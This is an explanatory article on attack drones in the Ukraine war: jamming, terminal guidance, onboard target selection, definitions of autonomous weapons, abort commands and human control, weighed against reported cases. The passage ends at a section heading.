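# Autonomous attack drones that lose contact with their operators: jamming, abort commands and human control

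## How an attack drone is controlled and what jamming takes away

An attack drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a weapon to its target or, in cheaper models, explodes on impact. The war that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made attack drones a mass product. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts Ukraine's 2024 output of small first-person-view drones alone at more than 1.5 million. The study is based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers.

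Most of these drones depend on a radio connection to a person. Enemies jam that connection, and armies have responded with software that lets the drone finish the attack without it. But the operator also needs the connection to call off the attack. How much control the operator loses depends on when the connection breaks, so this section goes through one attack in order.

### One attack from launch to impact

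The link is the connection that carries commands to the drone and sends video and status reports, such as battery charge and signal strength, back to the operator. With satellite navigation (GPS and its Russian, European and Chinese counterparts), the drone computes its own position from satellite signals without using the operator's radio. A drone can therefore lose the link and keep satellite navigation, or lose satellite navigation and keep the link.

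An attack begins with transit, the flight out. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone sees through its nose camera and controls pitch, roll, yaw and throttle by hand, so the link carries commands up and video down continuously. A pilot who can recognise a road or a tree line has little need for satellite navigation. A drone that flies itself between waypoints relies heavily on satellite navigation but can cover most of the distance with the link idle.

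Over the target area, the pilot begins to search. The link carries the same traffic as before, but the pilot now relies mainly on the video and sends commands mostly to point the camera somewhere new. Often a reconnaissance drone has already found something and passed on its coordinates, and satellite navigation then links those coordinates to what the pilot sees on the screen.

The pilot identifies targets almost entirely from the video. They have to tell a real tank from the inflatable decoys that both armies put out, and a van carrying soldiers from one carrying a family. On cheap drones, many of which still use analogue cameras, the picture is poor even before any jamming.

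The next step is approval, the decision to attack a particular object. This requires hardly any radio traffic. In a hand-flown attack, there may be no separate approval message, because once someone decides to attack, the pilot just steers the drone into the target. With onboard guidance, approval becomes a distinct act. When the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated its guidance module to CSIS, the pilot flipped one switch, a red square closed around a truck on the screen, and software took over the flying.

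The final approach places the greatest demands on the link. A pilot flying by hand needs an up-to-date picture to correct the course until impact, but CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds. A vehicle at 60 km/h (a speed chosen for illustration) covers 33 to 50 metres in that time. The pilot can break off the attack by steering away, without a special abort function, but only while the drone still receives steering commands.

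### Why links fail, and why they fail near the target

Jamming a radio signal means transmitting enough noise that the receiver cannot decode it. According to CSIS, Russian units use portable jammers that cover a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, and large generator-powered ones that disrupt much wider areas. The commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces has complained that Ukraine's own jamming frequently interferes with its drones.

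Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. A drone whose satellite navigation is spoofed computes a wrong position while its receiver appears to work normally. A jammed receiver, by contrast, shows a fault. On the VGI-9, a Ukrainian guidance system, the pilot's screen displays the signal-to-noise ratio, which falls to around zero or below under heavy jamming. Such readings are usually in decibels, where zero means the signal and noise are equally strong.

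Links also fail without enemy interference. Hills and buildings block radio, and a drone beyond the radio horizon needs a relay to stay in contact. The War Zone's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way Into Ukraine's FPV Drones*, an article from the early period of this technology, points out that the link gets worse on the drone's last run, when it flies very low among trees and ground clutter at its greatest distance from the pilot. Video often turns patchy or cuts out just before impact. Qubit's *Autonóm fegyverek a jövő hadseregében* ("Autonomous weapons in the army of the future") cites accounts from operators who lost the picture a few hundred metres short of the target, after which the drone flew on blind and crashed, or wandered until the battery ran out.

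A jammer that sits on or beside the target adds an effect of plain geometry. Radio power spreads over the surface of a growing sphere, so a transmitter of power P delivers P/(4πd²) per square metre at distance d. What matters at the drone's receiver is how the jammer compares with the operator:

jammer ÷ operator = (jammer's power ÷ operator's power) × (distance to operator ÷ distance to jammer)²

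Suppose the operator and the jammer have equal transmitters, and the drone is 10 km from the operator and 1 km from the jammer. The first factor is 1 and the second is 10², so the jammer's signal is 100 times stronger than the operator's when it reaches the drone. The table shows values for the same drone at points on a straight line between the two. All the numbers in it are invented for illustration.

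| Drone's distance from operator | Drone's distance from jammer | Jammer's strength relative to operator's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 9 km | about 0.05 |
| 5.5 km | 5.5 km | 1 |
| 10 km | 1 km | 100 |
| 10.7 km | 0.3 km | about 1,270 |

In practice, radios use directional antennas and techniques for avoiding interference, and jammers do not transmit at the same power as operators. These differences change where the link breaks, but the link still becomes easier to jam as the drone approaches the target.

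Jamming affects the two halves of the link unequally because it acts on receivers, and the command receiver is on the drone while the video receiver is with the operator. When the drone in the example is 1 km from the jammer, the operator's receiver is 10 km from the drone and 11 km from the jammer, so video and noise reach it at about the same strength. At the drone, the noise is about 100 times as strong as the commands. The operator may therefore still have some kind of picture, perhaps of a civilian car pulling up beside the target, after the drone has stopped receiving commands.

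### Kinds of drone

What a broken link costs also depends on the aircraft. A remotely piloted drone has a person at the controls throughout. The basic FPV drone is the common case, and without its link it has nothing to steer by. (Some FPV drones trail a glass fibre in place of the radio, up to about 20 km of it according to Qubit, and radio jamming does not touch them.)

The term "one-way attack drone" usually means a drone that flies a planned route to a fixed place and does not return. The long-range Ukrainian models that CSIS describes follow more than 1,000 waypoints around Russian air defences and cross a belt of jamming about 60 km wide along the border. When satellite navigation is unavailable, an onboard computer compares the camera's view with stored satellite and terrain data to find the drone's position. Such a drone may not need a link to an operator to reach its target, because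 people chose the refinery or airfield before launch.

A loitering munition flies to an area, circles there and strikes when a target turns up. Russia's Lancet and the American Switchblade are well-known examples. These weapons are designed to let the target be chosen late in the flight. If a person is to make that choice, the link to the operator has to last until then.

A drone's type is a poor guide to whether anybody is in contact with it at the end of its flight. The Shahed is an Iranian-designed one-way attack drone that Russia launches in large numbers. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that some have a camera and a radio that passes signals from one drone to the next, which could let someone steer the last stretch by hand. CSIS found that Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi flies parts of its route by itself, but its final approach is mainly manual. The categories also overlap,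 because an FPV drone that explodes on impact makes a one-way trip too.

### What the drone does for itself

A better guide is how much of the attack people have handed over to the software. Three grades matter here.

**Terminal guidance** is onboard software that steers the drone through the last part of its flight to a target a person has chosen. For example, the pilot of a drone with a VGI-9 confirms a tank by eye and locks on, and the drone flies the rest of the way without further input. The pilot can still adjust the aim point if the link survives. A simpler system only holds the last course after the link drops, and The War Zone suspected that the early Ukrainian videos showed nothing more than this. Holding a course is enough to hit a parked truck, but the software has to track a moving one.

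Terminal guidance can beat a jammer on the target only if the drone locks on before it enters the jammed zone. CSIS gives an average lock-on range of 1 km in combat and 2 km in the best conditions, both well outside a 300-metre jammed zone. But *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025), a report for the Institute for the Study of War, cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who called the technology "raw" in May 2025 and said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Much of the CSIS evidence comes from companies with a product to sell, so the longer ranges probably apply to good equipment in good conditions.

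**Finding a chosen target again** is the next grade, as when a drone loses a tank behind smoke and picks it up on the far side. Ukrainian specialists interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) describe this as a remedy for jamming. They say jamming may disturb the drone for a while, but computer vision then finds the target and the drone resumes its attack.

When a drone loses its target and tries to find it again, the software has to decide whether an object in view is the one the pilot chose, a judgement that terminal guidance leaves with the pilot. Unbroken tracking follows one object from frame to frame. A drone that has lost its target has to compare what is now in view with a stored image and take the closest match, which in a column of similar trucks may be a different truck. Even an established lock can go wrong. Stepanenko mentions footage from January 2024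 in which a Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

**Onboard target selection** means that the drone itself picks what to strike from a class of targets or within an area. For example, an operator sends a drone with stored images of military vehicles to a stretch of road, and it attacks the first good match. Stepanenko describes a Russian drone, flown in test groups of two to six in May 2025, that reportedly detects, classifies and selects targets and needs no operator to authorise the strike. Such claims deserve some caution because, as A News notes in a 2026 explainer on autonomous weapons, public information does not always show how much people were involved in a given attack.

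### Where the autonomous weapon begins

The most widely used definition of an autonomous weapon system comes from the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive that governs autonomy in American weapons. It describes a system that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the only change from the 2012 definition was the removal of "human" before "operator", but the new directive defines an operator as a person.

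The directive contrasts this with a semi-autonomous weapon, which is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks can be a specific target group, but a model of tank cannot, because it is a class. The directive explicitly lists terminal guidance as compatible with semi-autonomous status, whereas a weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous.

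The directive does not specifically address finding a lost target again. The closest case it covers is a homing munition that locks on after launch, which counts as semi-autonomous if its users' tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker will have only the chosen targets in view. By that reasoning, a drone that finds a lone tank again in an open field also counts as semi-autonomous, but it is much less clear whether a drone doing the same on a busy road does.

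The United Nations talks on the subject have worked towards their own definition. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator's intervention in those tasks. It adds that a weapon still fits the description if a person set the target's parameters. An earlier draft had only "select and engage", and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from a disarmament group that follows the talks, lists "identify" among the most debated issues of the week. Adding "identify" can only narrow the definition, since a weapon must then perform all three tasks to fall under it.

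The experts revised the text again before they finished in September 2026. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained shortly before adoption that the test is what a system "is capable of", whatever purpose its designers had in mind, and that it includes systems that select their own targets within a class. The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends instead on intended use, so the two approaches may classify a drone differently if its software can select targets but its unit means to use only the lock-on.

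Neither definition requires artificial intelligence or covers every drone. CSIS notes that Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, and in everyday usage Ukrainians often call anything unmanned "autonomous". A headline about an autonomous drone may therefore describe one with terminal guidance or one that a pilot flies by hand.

### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and manufacturers mostly describe human control in terms of a loop. A human "in the loop" takes part in the critical decision, normally by approving the strike. A human "on the loop" watches while the system carries out stages of the task by itself, and can step in. When humans are "out of the loop", nobody takes part after activation or is able to. Irina Terekh, who heads the Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point, told UNN that her company uses the first two approaches.

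These labels describe how the operator and the weapon divide the work while everything functions. "On the loop" assumes a link, because an operator who can neither see what the weapon is doing nor send it commands cannot supervise it. The American directive calls such weapons operator-supervised autonomous weapons, designed to let operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable. If jamming cuts the link, the human is out of the loop, even though the weapon's software has not changed.

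The term "in the loop" also leaves open when a person must be involved. If the link fails before a person approves the strike, the army may lose only the drone, unless the lost-link rule (the instruction, set before launch, for what the drone does when the link fails) is to attack anyway. If the link fails after approval, a drone with terminal guidance flies on, and the person who approved the strike can no longer affect it.

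One CSIS study describes Ukrainian practice as human-in-the-loop, with operators able to override the autonomous functions. It also describes a drone that locks on to its target from outside the jammer's range and "proceeds without a human in the loop". The same drone can fit both descriptions within a few seconds.

A drone with onboard guidance can steer to its target without a radio link, so jamming no longer protects a tank from it. But an order to stop the attack still has to come by radio, and the jammer can block it. A 2026 analysis by Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) says onboard guidance makes a drone immune to jamming because it no longer needs a link, which is fair only as a description of the steering.

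## The military case for drones that carry on without their operator

Put together from the statements of officials, drone makers and analysts, the case for letting a drone finish its attack alone has five premises:

1. The enemy will cut the link.
2. A drone that stops when its link fails is wasted.
3. Software can finish the attack well enough.
4. Other remedies do not suffice.
5. An opponent will build such drones anyway.

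If all five claims hold, an army that requires its drones to stay in radio contact loses targets and gains nothing in return. But some of the claims hold better than others, and together they make a much stronger case for terminal guidance than for a drone that picks its own target.

### Enemies will cut the link

The most quoted figure for Ukrainian drone losses, 10,000 a month, comes from *Meatgrinder*, a 2023 study of Russian tactics by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. The same passage puts Russian jamming at roughly one or more major systems for each 10 km of front. According to the drone news site UAS Vision, three unnamed Ukrainian officers gave the loss figure in interviews in April and May 2023.

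Qubit repeats RUSI's figure of 10,000 a month in the present tense and attributes the losses mainly to jamming. RUSI gave it as a total for uncrewed aircraft losses, next to its remarks on jamming, and did not say what share jamming caused. The figure also dates from when the drone war was smaller. Ukrainian industry aimed to build 4.5 million uncrewed aircraft in 2025, or 375,000 a month, according to RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’*. Losses of 10,000 a month would be less than 3 per cent of that monthly target.

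Qubit also gives hit rates for Ukrainian FPV pilots of 40 to 60 per cent in 2023 and less than 20 to 30 per cent by the middle of 2024, but names no source for either. The earlier rate applies to favourable conditions and the later one to heavily jammed sectors, so some of the drop would appear even if nothing had changed between the two years.

Newer figures are scarce, and they don't separate losses to jamming from other losses. *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, an article in the Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi about a later RUSI study, says that about a tenth of Ukraine's strike drones reach well-defended sites in Russia. Guns and missiles shoot down many of the rest. A comparable hit rate for FPV drones in 2026 is hard to find.

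The best recent evidence on jamming comes from Watling's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (2025), which draws on visits to Ukrainian units and the Ukrainian armed forces' own statistics. Watling gives no percentage for jamming's effect, but he found that it can effectively close part of the battlefield to radio-controlled FPVs. He also found that armies have largely moved from big dedicated jamming vehicles to scattered antennas and power units, whose parts soldiers can replace quickly. A count of major systems per 10 km would miss much of this equipment.

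So the premise is true in some places but not everywhere, since pilots still fly drones by hand. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), based on 18 months of visits to makers, test ranges and front-line units, found that drones under full human control were still far more abundant than semi-autonomous ones and caused most battlefield wounds.

### A drone that stops is wasted

The cheapest attack drones cost about $400, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national-security site. At that price, missing the target matters more than losing the drone. In 2025 a Ukrainian unit targeted a Russian drone team that had moved into abandoned warehouses near the border village of Borysivka. The New York Times reports that jammers stopped two ordinary quadcopters, one after the other, leaving the Russian team in place.

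A drone that hits nothing can still be useful. The Ukrainian units that Watling studied keep FPVs over enemy positions during an assault, and many of these drones never find a target. But they stop Russian soldiers from moving, so information the attackers gathered about the defences an hour or a day earlier stays accurate. Watling makes a similar point about the "powered bombs" that both sides send at targets further back, which navigate without a pilot. Air defences shoot many of them down, but this reveals where the air defences are and uses up their interceptors.

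The argument for letting a drone carry on without its operator is sound for a single attack on a single target, but it leaves out the harm the drone might do. An army that gives up a drone loses a few hundred dollars and an opportunity. If the drone instead completes its attack on the wrong truck, or on the right truck after a family has pulled up beside it, the harm is much greater and falls mostly on the people in the car.

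### Software can finish the attack well enough

The third drone at Borysivka was a Bumblebee, from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The pilot and his navigator chose a building together and checked it against a digital map, then the pilot switched control to the software. The Bumblebee lost its signal on the way down but carried on and exploded against an outside wall of the building, while another drone filmed. The New York Times could not establish whether it had hurt anyone.

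That is decent evidence that terminal guidance can carry an attack on a building through jamming. A building, of course, stays where it is.

Most of the larger figures come from companies that sell these systems. According to a manufacturer's pamphlet, the Bumblebee had made more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025, but that figure does not show how many hit their targets. The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics makes Underdog, a module that adds "pixel lock" (terminal guidance to an object the pilot marks on the screen) to other makers' drones. The company says the module's range increased from 400 metres in early versions to 2,000 metres by summer 2025. By the end of that year it had supplied more than 50,000 modules, equivalent to about 1 per cent of Ukraine's 2025 production target for all uncrewed aircraft.

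The New York Times watched a test of Underdog in a field in western Ukraine. A pilot locked an unarmed drone on to a moving car, took his hands off the controller, and let it dive. Just before impact he took control back and steered away. He repeated this for half an hour, and the driver's attempts to evade the drone all failed. The test showed that the software can follow a car. The pilot could also abort each dive, because nobody was jamming him. But conditions were easy: daylight, low speeds, no power lines, and a single vehicle with nothing nearby that the software could confuse it with.

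CSIS claims that autonomous navigation makes drone strikes three to four times more likely to succeed. An increase that large is possible only where hand-flown drones fail most of the time, because tripling a 40 per cent success rate would give an impossible 120 per cent.

People who use the equipment are less enthusiastic. Technicians, including a captain who integrates new technology into Ukraine's Khartia Brigade, told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons in skilled human hands. An experienced drone commander told Watling that his pilots would never use pixel lock if they could keep the video feed, because against most targets it brings "a massive reduction in effectiveness". The exceptions are air-defence systems, other drones and jamming antennas, which all have fairly regular outlines.

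Why would a pilot turn down software that ignores jamming? A small calculation makes the choice clearer. Let q be the chance that the link fails on the final run, h the chance of a hit when a pilot flies with a working link, and a the chance of a hit when software flies. Assume that a hand-flown drone always misses once its link has gone. The chances of a hit are then:

- flying by hand only: (1 − q) × h
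- software in reserve, which takes over only if the link fails: (1 − q) × h + q × a
- handing over to the software before the jammed zone, whatever the link does: a

Early handover beats flying by hand only when a is greater than (1 − q) × h. The table illustrates this with invented values, h = 0.6 and a = 0.3.

| Share of runs on which the link fails | By hand only | Software in reserve | Early handover |
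|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

With these numbers, a pilot in a lightly jammed sector does better to keep control, which fits what the commander said. Keeping the software in reserve is never worse than flying by hand, and it lets the pilot break off the attack for as long as the link lasts. However, the pilot must have marked the target before the link fails. The calculation also counts every hit as a success, including those somebody would have wanted to stop.

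Opinion of FPV drones may be shifting. A former member of an FPV team wrote in War on the Rocks that he had ended his deployment "a bit disillusioned" with them. The commentary site Trench Art replies that AI guidance has since largely solved the jamming problem, with large-scale use on FPVs from 2025 and on fixed-wing drones from 2026. Watling did his interviews in August 2025, so the software may have improved since. Nobody seems to have published an independently measured hit rate for locked-on drones, which would settle the matter. For now, the evidence supports the military case for such drones against distinctive or stationary targets, and in places where the pilot would otherwise have no link at all.

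### Other remedies do not suffice

Instead of relying on autonomous software, a military can keep a person in contact with the drone through a fibre-optic cable or a better radio link, or it can use more drones.

| Remedy | Range | Weight | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | Up to about 20 km | The reel displaces explosive or sensors | Up to $500 per cable | Can lead the enemy back to the launch site |
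| Stronger radios and relays | Grows with each relay | Little on the attack drone, but a relay may be a second aircraft | The relay and the people who run it | A jammer beside the target still has the advantage of distance |
| More drones | Unchanged | None added | From about $400 each | The same jammer can stop them all, and each needs a pilot |

The serious alternative to autonomy is control through a fibre-optic cable, which is immune to jamming. Russia began flying fibre-optic drones in the spring of 2024, but Qubit calls the technology a dead end, for the reasons in the table. Qubit also reports that Ukrainian units have several times followed a fibre back to a Russian drone base and destroyed the base with HIMARS rockets.

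The cost objection to fibre-optic drones is weaker than it looks. Adding a $500 cable to a $400 drone multiplies its price by 2.25, so the cable pays for itself if it multiplies the hit rate by more than that. If jamming had cut the hit rate from 60 to 20 per cent (illustrative figures), a cable that restored it would triple the hit rate and justify its price, ignoring the smaller warhead. Russian units evidently think the cable is worth the money. Watling lists fibre-optic FPVs among the weapons they used to hunt Ukrainian jammers, radars, command posts and drone pilots in 2025.

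He also found that most FPV kills happen within 3 km either side of Ukraine's forward positions. A 20 km reel of fibre is long enough to cover that even if the pilot is some way back, and the fibre carries the abort command as well as the steering. The claim that autonomy is necessary is therefore doubtful for short-range attacks, though it is stronger for attacks beyond the length of the cable.

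Better radios help less as the drone gets closer to the jammer. In the earlier example, where the noise 1 km from the jammer was 100 times as strong as the operator's signal, the operator would need 100 times the power to match the noise, or an antenna that focused the signal enough to have the same effect. A relay drone 1 km from the attack drone could also match it. But once the attack drone is 300 metres from the jammer, the noise is about 11 times as strong as the relay's signal, so the relay would have to follow the attack drone towards the jammer. Transmitting also reveals where drone crews are, which makes them targets. Watling saw reconnaissance teams with up to 1.5 tonnes of equipment, which they cannot move quickly.

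Sending more drones raises the chance of a hit if each drone succeeds or fails independently. If each has a 20 per cent chance of hitting, a figure invented for this example, five drones have a 67 per cent chance of at least one hit, and ten have an 89 per cent chance. This calculation does not hold under jamming, because a jammer tends to stop the second drone for the same reason as the first, as happened at Borysivka.

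Laser-guided artillery shells are invulnerable to jamming, according to Watling, and ordinary howitzers and mortars keep working when heavy jamming makes drones inefficient. Senior officers in Ukraine's drone regiments told him that they use FPV drones very inefficiently because they lack other means. Ukraine's case for drones that carry on without their operator therefore rests partly on its shortage of other weapons, and would not apply unchanged to an army with plenty of artillery.

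His list of good targets for pixel lock also suggests a narrower use for the technology. If locked-on drones work well against jamming antennas, a unit could use them against the jammers and fly its other drones manually.

### Pilots are scarce, and the enemy hunts them

Ukraine would have a reason to want drones that need fewer people even if its radios worked perfectly. FPV pilots have to stay still while flying, and Russian forces search for them. Forces News quotes Professor Bronk of RUSI as saying that more drone operators died one summer because Russia had targeted their hiding places. According to The Cipher Brief, one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its operators in one week to Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit. The wounded wait 24 to 72 hours for evacuation. Front-line units are at 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength, and some are as low as 30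 per cent.

Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said the country "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield". His near-term aim was to let operators fly drones from anywhere in Ukraine, and his final aim was full autonomy.

These aims conflict. A pilot in a distant city is safer but depends on a longer link. If the link holds, the pilot can still call off an attack. A fully autonomous drone operates without the link and without a pilot who can call off its attack.

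The shortage of people also supports giving drones more autonomy than jamming alone would justify. Terminal guidance still needs one pilot per drone until lock-on. Watling noticed that Ukrainian operators can see far more targets than they can hit. An army that wants one person to run ten attacks at once will want drones that find their own targets, even without jamming.

### An opponent will do it anyway

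Russian and Ukrainian developers both say they already have terminal guidance, software that steers a drone through its final approach to a target. Stepanenko reports that in May 2025 Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on targets its operators have chosen. Two Russian technical intelligence reports on the Bumblebee, which The New York Times obtained or saw described, treated the drone as a sign of what was coming, and one predicted that its range of uses "will continue to expand". The founder of X-Drone, a Ukrainian company, says it has trained software to hunt for a stationary target such as an oil-storage tank and hit it without a pilot. The small computers that run such programs cost a few hundred dollars, so neither side can stop the other from adopting the technology.

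A Russian drone that ignores jamming makes Ukrainian jammers less useful, so Ukraine needs other ways to bring it down, but it does not affect the links to Ukraine's own drones. The enemy having this technology is therefore not enough reason on its own for an army to adopt it. The army also has to show that the technology wins engagements, which depends on whether the software is good enough.

Fear of a rival's autonomous drones is a reason to build them, but also to want a rule that binds the rival. In Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Gerald Mako expects that once one side fields swarms that attack without human approval, others will feel compelled to automate their defences, risking rapid, unintended escalation. He wants Washington to specify when drones may attack without a human decision and to agree limits with its allies.

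### What people handed over in the reported cases

Journalists and officials have called several quite different attacks autonomous. The table sets out what each reportedly involved, starting with the least delegation.

| Case | What people chose | What the software did | The link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian tank strike, reported November 2025 | The individual target | Steered to it | Disrupted, by one account |
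| Zaporizhzhia petrol station, July 2026 | The petrol station | Chose the aim point | No antenna |
| Russia's V2U, from 2025 | A target or an area | Could select and attack | None in later examples |
| Test near Bakhmut, about mid-2024 | An area | Searched, selected and attacked | The drones cut it themselves |

The tank strike is the most ordinary of these examples. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, a Reuters report, Pavlov and Hunder (2025) quote a pilot with the call sign Mex, who says that without AI-assisted targeting his unit could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 km away. They explain that drones like his can fly on after losing contact, but they do not say that his did. That detail comes from Amy McAuliffe of the University of Notre Dame, who wrote in Salon in September 2026 that the operator chose the target and the drone guided itself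 after its link was disrupted. The evidence for the strike as a whole rests on one pilot's word. Borysivka, where a second drone filmed the impact, is the better-documented example of a drone continuing its attack after losing contact.

Mex says the software has a stored memory of cars, motorcycles and so on, and that when he places his marker from 2 or 3 km away, it adjusts to the vehicle. This matters for the grading because, although the adjustment only corrects his aim when there is one vehicle on the road, the software may be selecting which one to target when three are close together.

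On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. According to the Ukrainian account in Kramer (2026), *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, operators programmed the drone to fly to the station, where it chose its exact target, most likely propane tanks, which its makers had trained it to recognise. Investigators say that its computer was unencrypted and that they read its stored terrain images and the code listing its targets. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers in two other drones were its Jetson Orin model.

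*NYT* (2026), a summary of Kramer's investigation by the Russian exile outlet Meduza, adds that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted any radio signal. It also notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The outside confirmation thus covers the computers in two similar drones, while everything about the software comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. Other reports, such as Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), retell the same investigation without corroborating it. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS analyst, says this would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings hold up, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* ("Russia tests a new AI weapon. There are first victims").

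The V2U may have no link to an operator at all. Salon reports that Russia fielded this drone in early 2025 and that Ukrainian specialists found a small Nvidia computer in the examples they recovered. Those recovered in late 2025 no longer had the external communications equipment that would suggest an operator. If they had no link, nobody could call them off after launch, even without jamming. Although the missing equipment is good evidence that there was no link, it is weak evidence that the drones chose their own targets, since a drone without an antenna might simply fly a planned route, as Rzeczpospolita notes of the Zaporizhzhia machines. The case for onboard target selection depends on what Ukrainian specialists found in the V2U's computer and how they interpret it.

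The Bakhmut case involves the most delegation but has the least evidence to support it. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) carried the claim on 10 June, and Ars Technica reported it the same month. Ten Ukrainian drones reportedly cut their communications near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers. The source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. Small Wars Journal notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably won't. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy's description of the weapon: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Salon points to other reports that the drones flew a preprogrammed mission, which would leave it unclear whether they selected any targets.

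Ukrainian minister Fedorov said in July 2026 that Ukraine had used a drone in occupied Crimea that chooses its own targets and has no radio connection to a pilot. He said it was not in mass production. His statement is more credible than a company's advertising because he was conceding something about his own side. It is still one man's statement, and Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those attacks.

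### How much delegation the argument supports

What jamming justifies depends on whether a person had already chosen the target when the link failed. If so, terminal guidance carries out that person's decision, and the drone needs nothing more from the operator unless circumstances change. The premises of the military case hold reasonably well here: the link often fails near the target, the drone would otherwise miss, and the software can steer at least to a distinctive object.

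The drawback is that an operator who loses contact can no longer abort the attack, and the drone can fly for longer in this state as the technology improves. At 100 km/h, a speed chosen for illustration, a drone covers Underdog's original 400 metres in about 14 seconds and its later 2,000 metres in 72, which is long enough for the situation on a road to change a lot. If the link fails at the start of the run, the operator may see the change or may see nothing at all, but either way they cannot act on the duty to cancel an attack that has become unlawful.

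If the link fails before anyone has chosen a target, the drone has no human decision to carry out. An army that lets it attack anyway is also assuming that no person could have chosen a target in time. That is sometimes true, for instance when a drone flies far beyond radio range to look for moving vehicles, but it is often false near the front, where a pilot with good equipment can lock on before the drone comes within range of a portable jammer.

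Selecting targets onboard is also harder for the software. In the calculation above, a was the chance of hitting an object that somebody had already picked. For a drone that selects its own target, a must also include the chance of picking correctly, which no independent source has measured in combat. Military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that the software does not understand a situation as an operator does. Another specialist told UNN that a drone sent 200 km on its own could build up errors along the way and endanger civilians or friendly troops. The drone at Zaporizhzhia flew into a wall while trying to find a petrol station whose location was fixed and mapped.

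The jamming argument fits two of the reported cases badly. The propane tanks at the petrol station were stationary, so people could have picked the aim point from a photograph before launch. Near Bakhmut, the drones reportedly switched off the link themselves, without the enemy cutting it.

Defenders of drones that select their own targets can fairly point out that a gunner cannot recall a shell either. Kramer also reports that some experts consider weapons that sense their targets before striking safer than shells that cannot. But a gunner chooses where the shell will land. A drone with terminal guidance, which steers itself to a target its operator has chosen, is much closer to this than a drone that selects its own target. The comparison with artillery supports drones that select targets only if their software chooses better within its area than a gunner would have chosen coordinates.

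The strongest reason to let a machine select targets is speed, which matters even when communications work. The Cipher Brief describes the Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor that detects and destroys incoming Russian drones without human approval for each one. In a mass attack, waiting for approval could lead to more deaths than it prevented. The Octopus targets uncrewed aircraft on their way to attack, which are much easier to identify correctly than a van on a road.

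## What an abort command is and when the law requires one

An abort command is an order, sent after launch, to call off the attack. A pilot flying by hand can steer away, but once software has taken over, the operator has to send a message that overrides it, and that message has to arrive in time. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how wars are fought, sometimes requires an attacker to stop an attack that has already begun. Lawyers disagree about what this means for a drone that can no longer receive the order.

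### Kinds of stop order

Several other ways of stopping an attack resemble an abort but work differently.

| Order or mechanism | What it does | Does it need the link? |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld approval | The attack never starts | No, if the drone may attack only with approval |
| Abort | Ends the attack on the current target | Yes |
| Recall | Ends the attack and brings the drone back | Yes, and enough battery for the return |
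| Retargeting | Moves the attack to another target | Yes |
| Deactivation | Switches off the weapon's ability to select and attack | Yes, unless a timer or sensor does it |
| Self-destruction | Destroys the drone | No, if a timer or sensor triggers it |

An abort is most easily confused with withheld approval. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) assign the two to different levels of human control, withheld approval to a human in the loop and an abort to a human on the loop. If jamming blocks the operator's signal, a drone that attacks unless vetoed will go ahead, while one that needs approval will hold its fire.

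Retargeting is a new attack, so somebody has to check the new target as carefully as the old one. Self-destruction isn't necessarily safe either, since a warhead that explodes above a street still throws fragments into it. Some weapons can instead neutralise themselves by making the warhead inert.

The law refers to cancelling an attack, which means giving it up, or suspending it, which means holding off while somebody checks. A quadcopter that is still searching can suspend an attack by hovering for a few minutes. In its final dive it can only break off, and it may not have enough battery for a second run.

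### The last moment at which an abort can work

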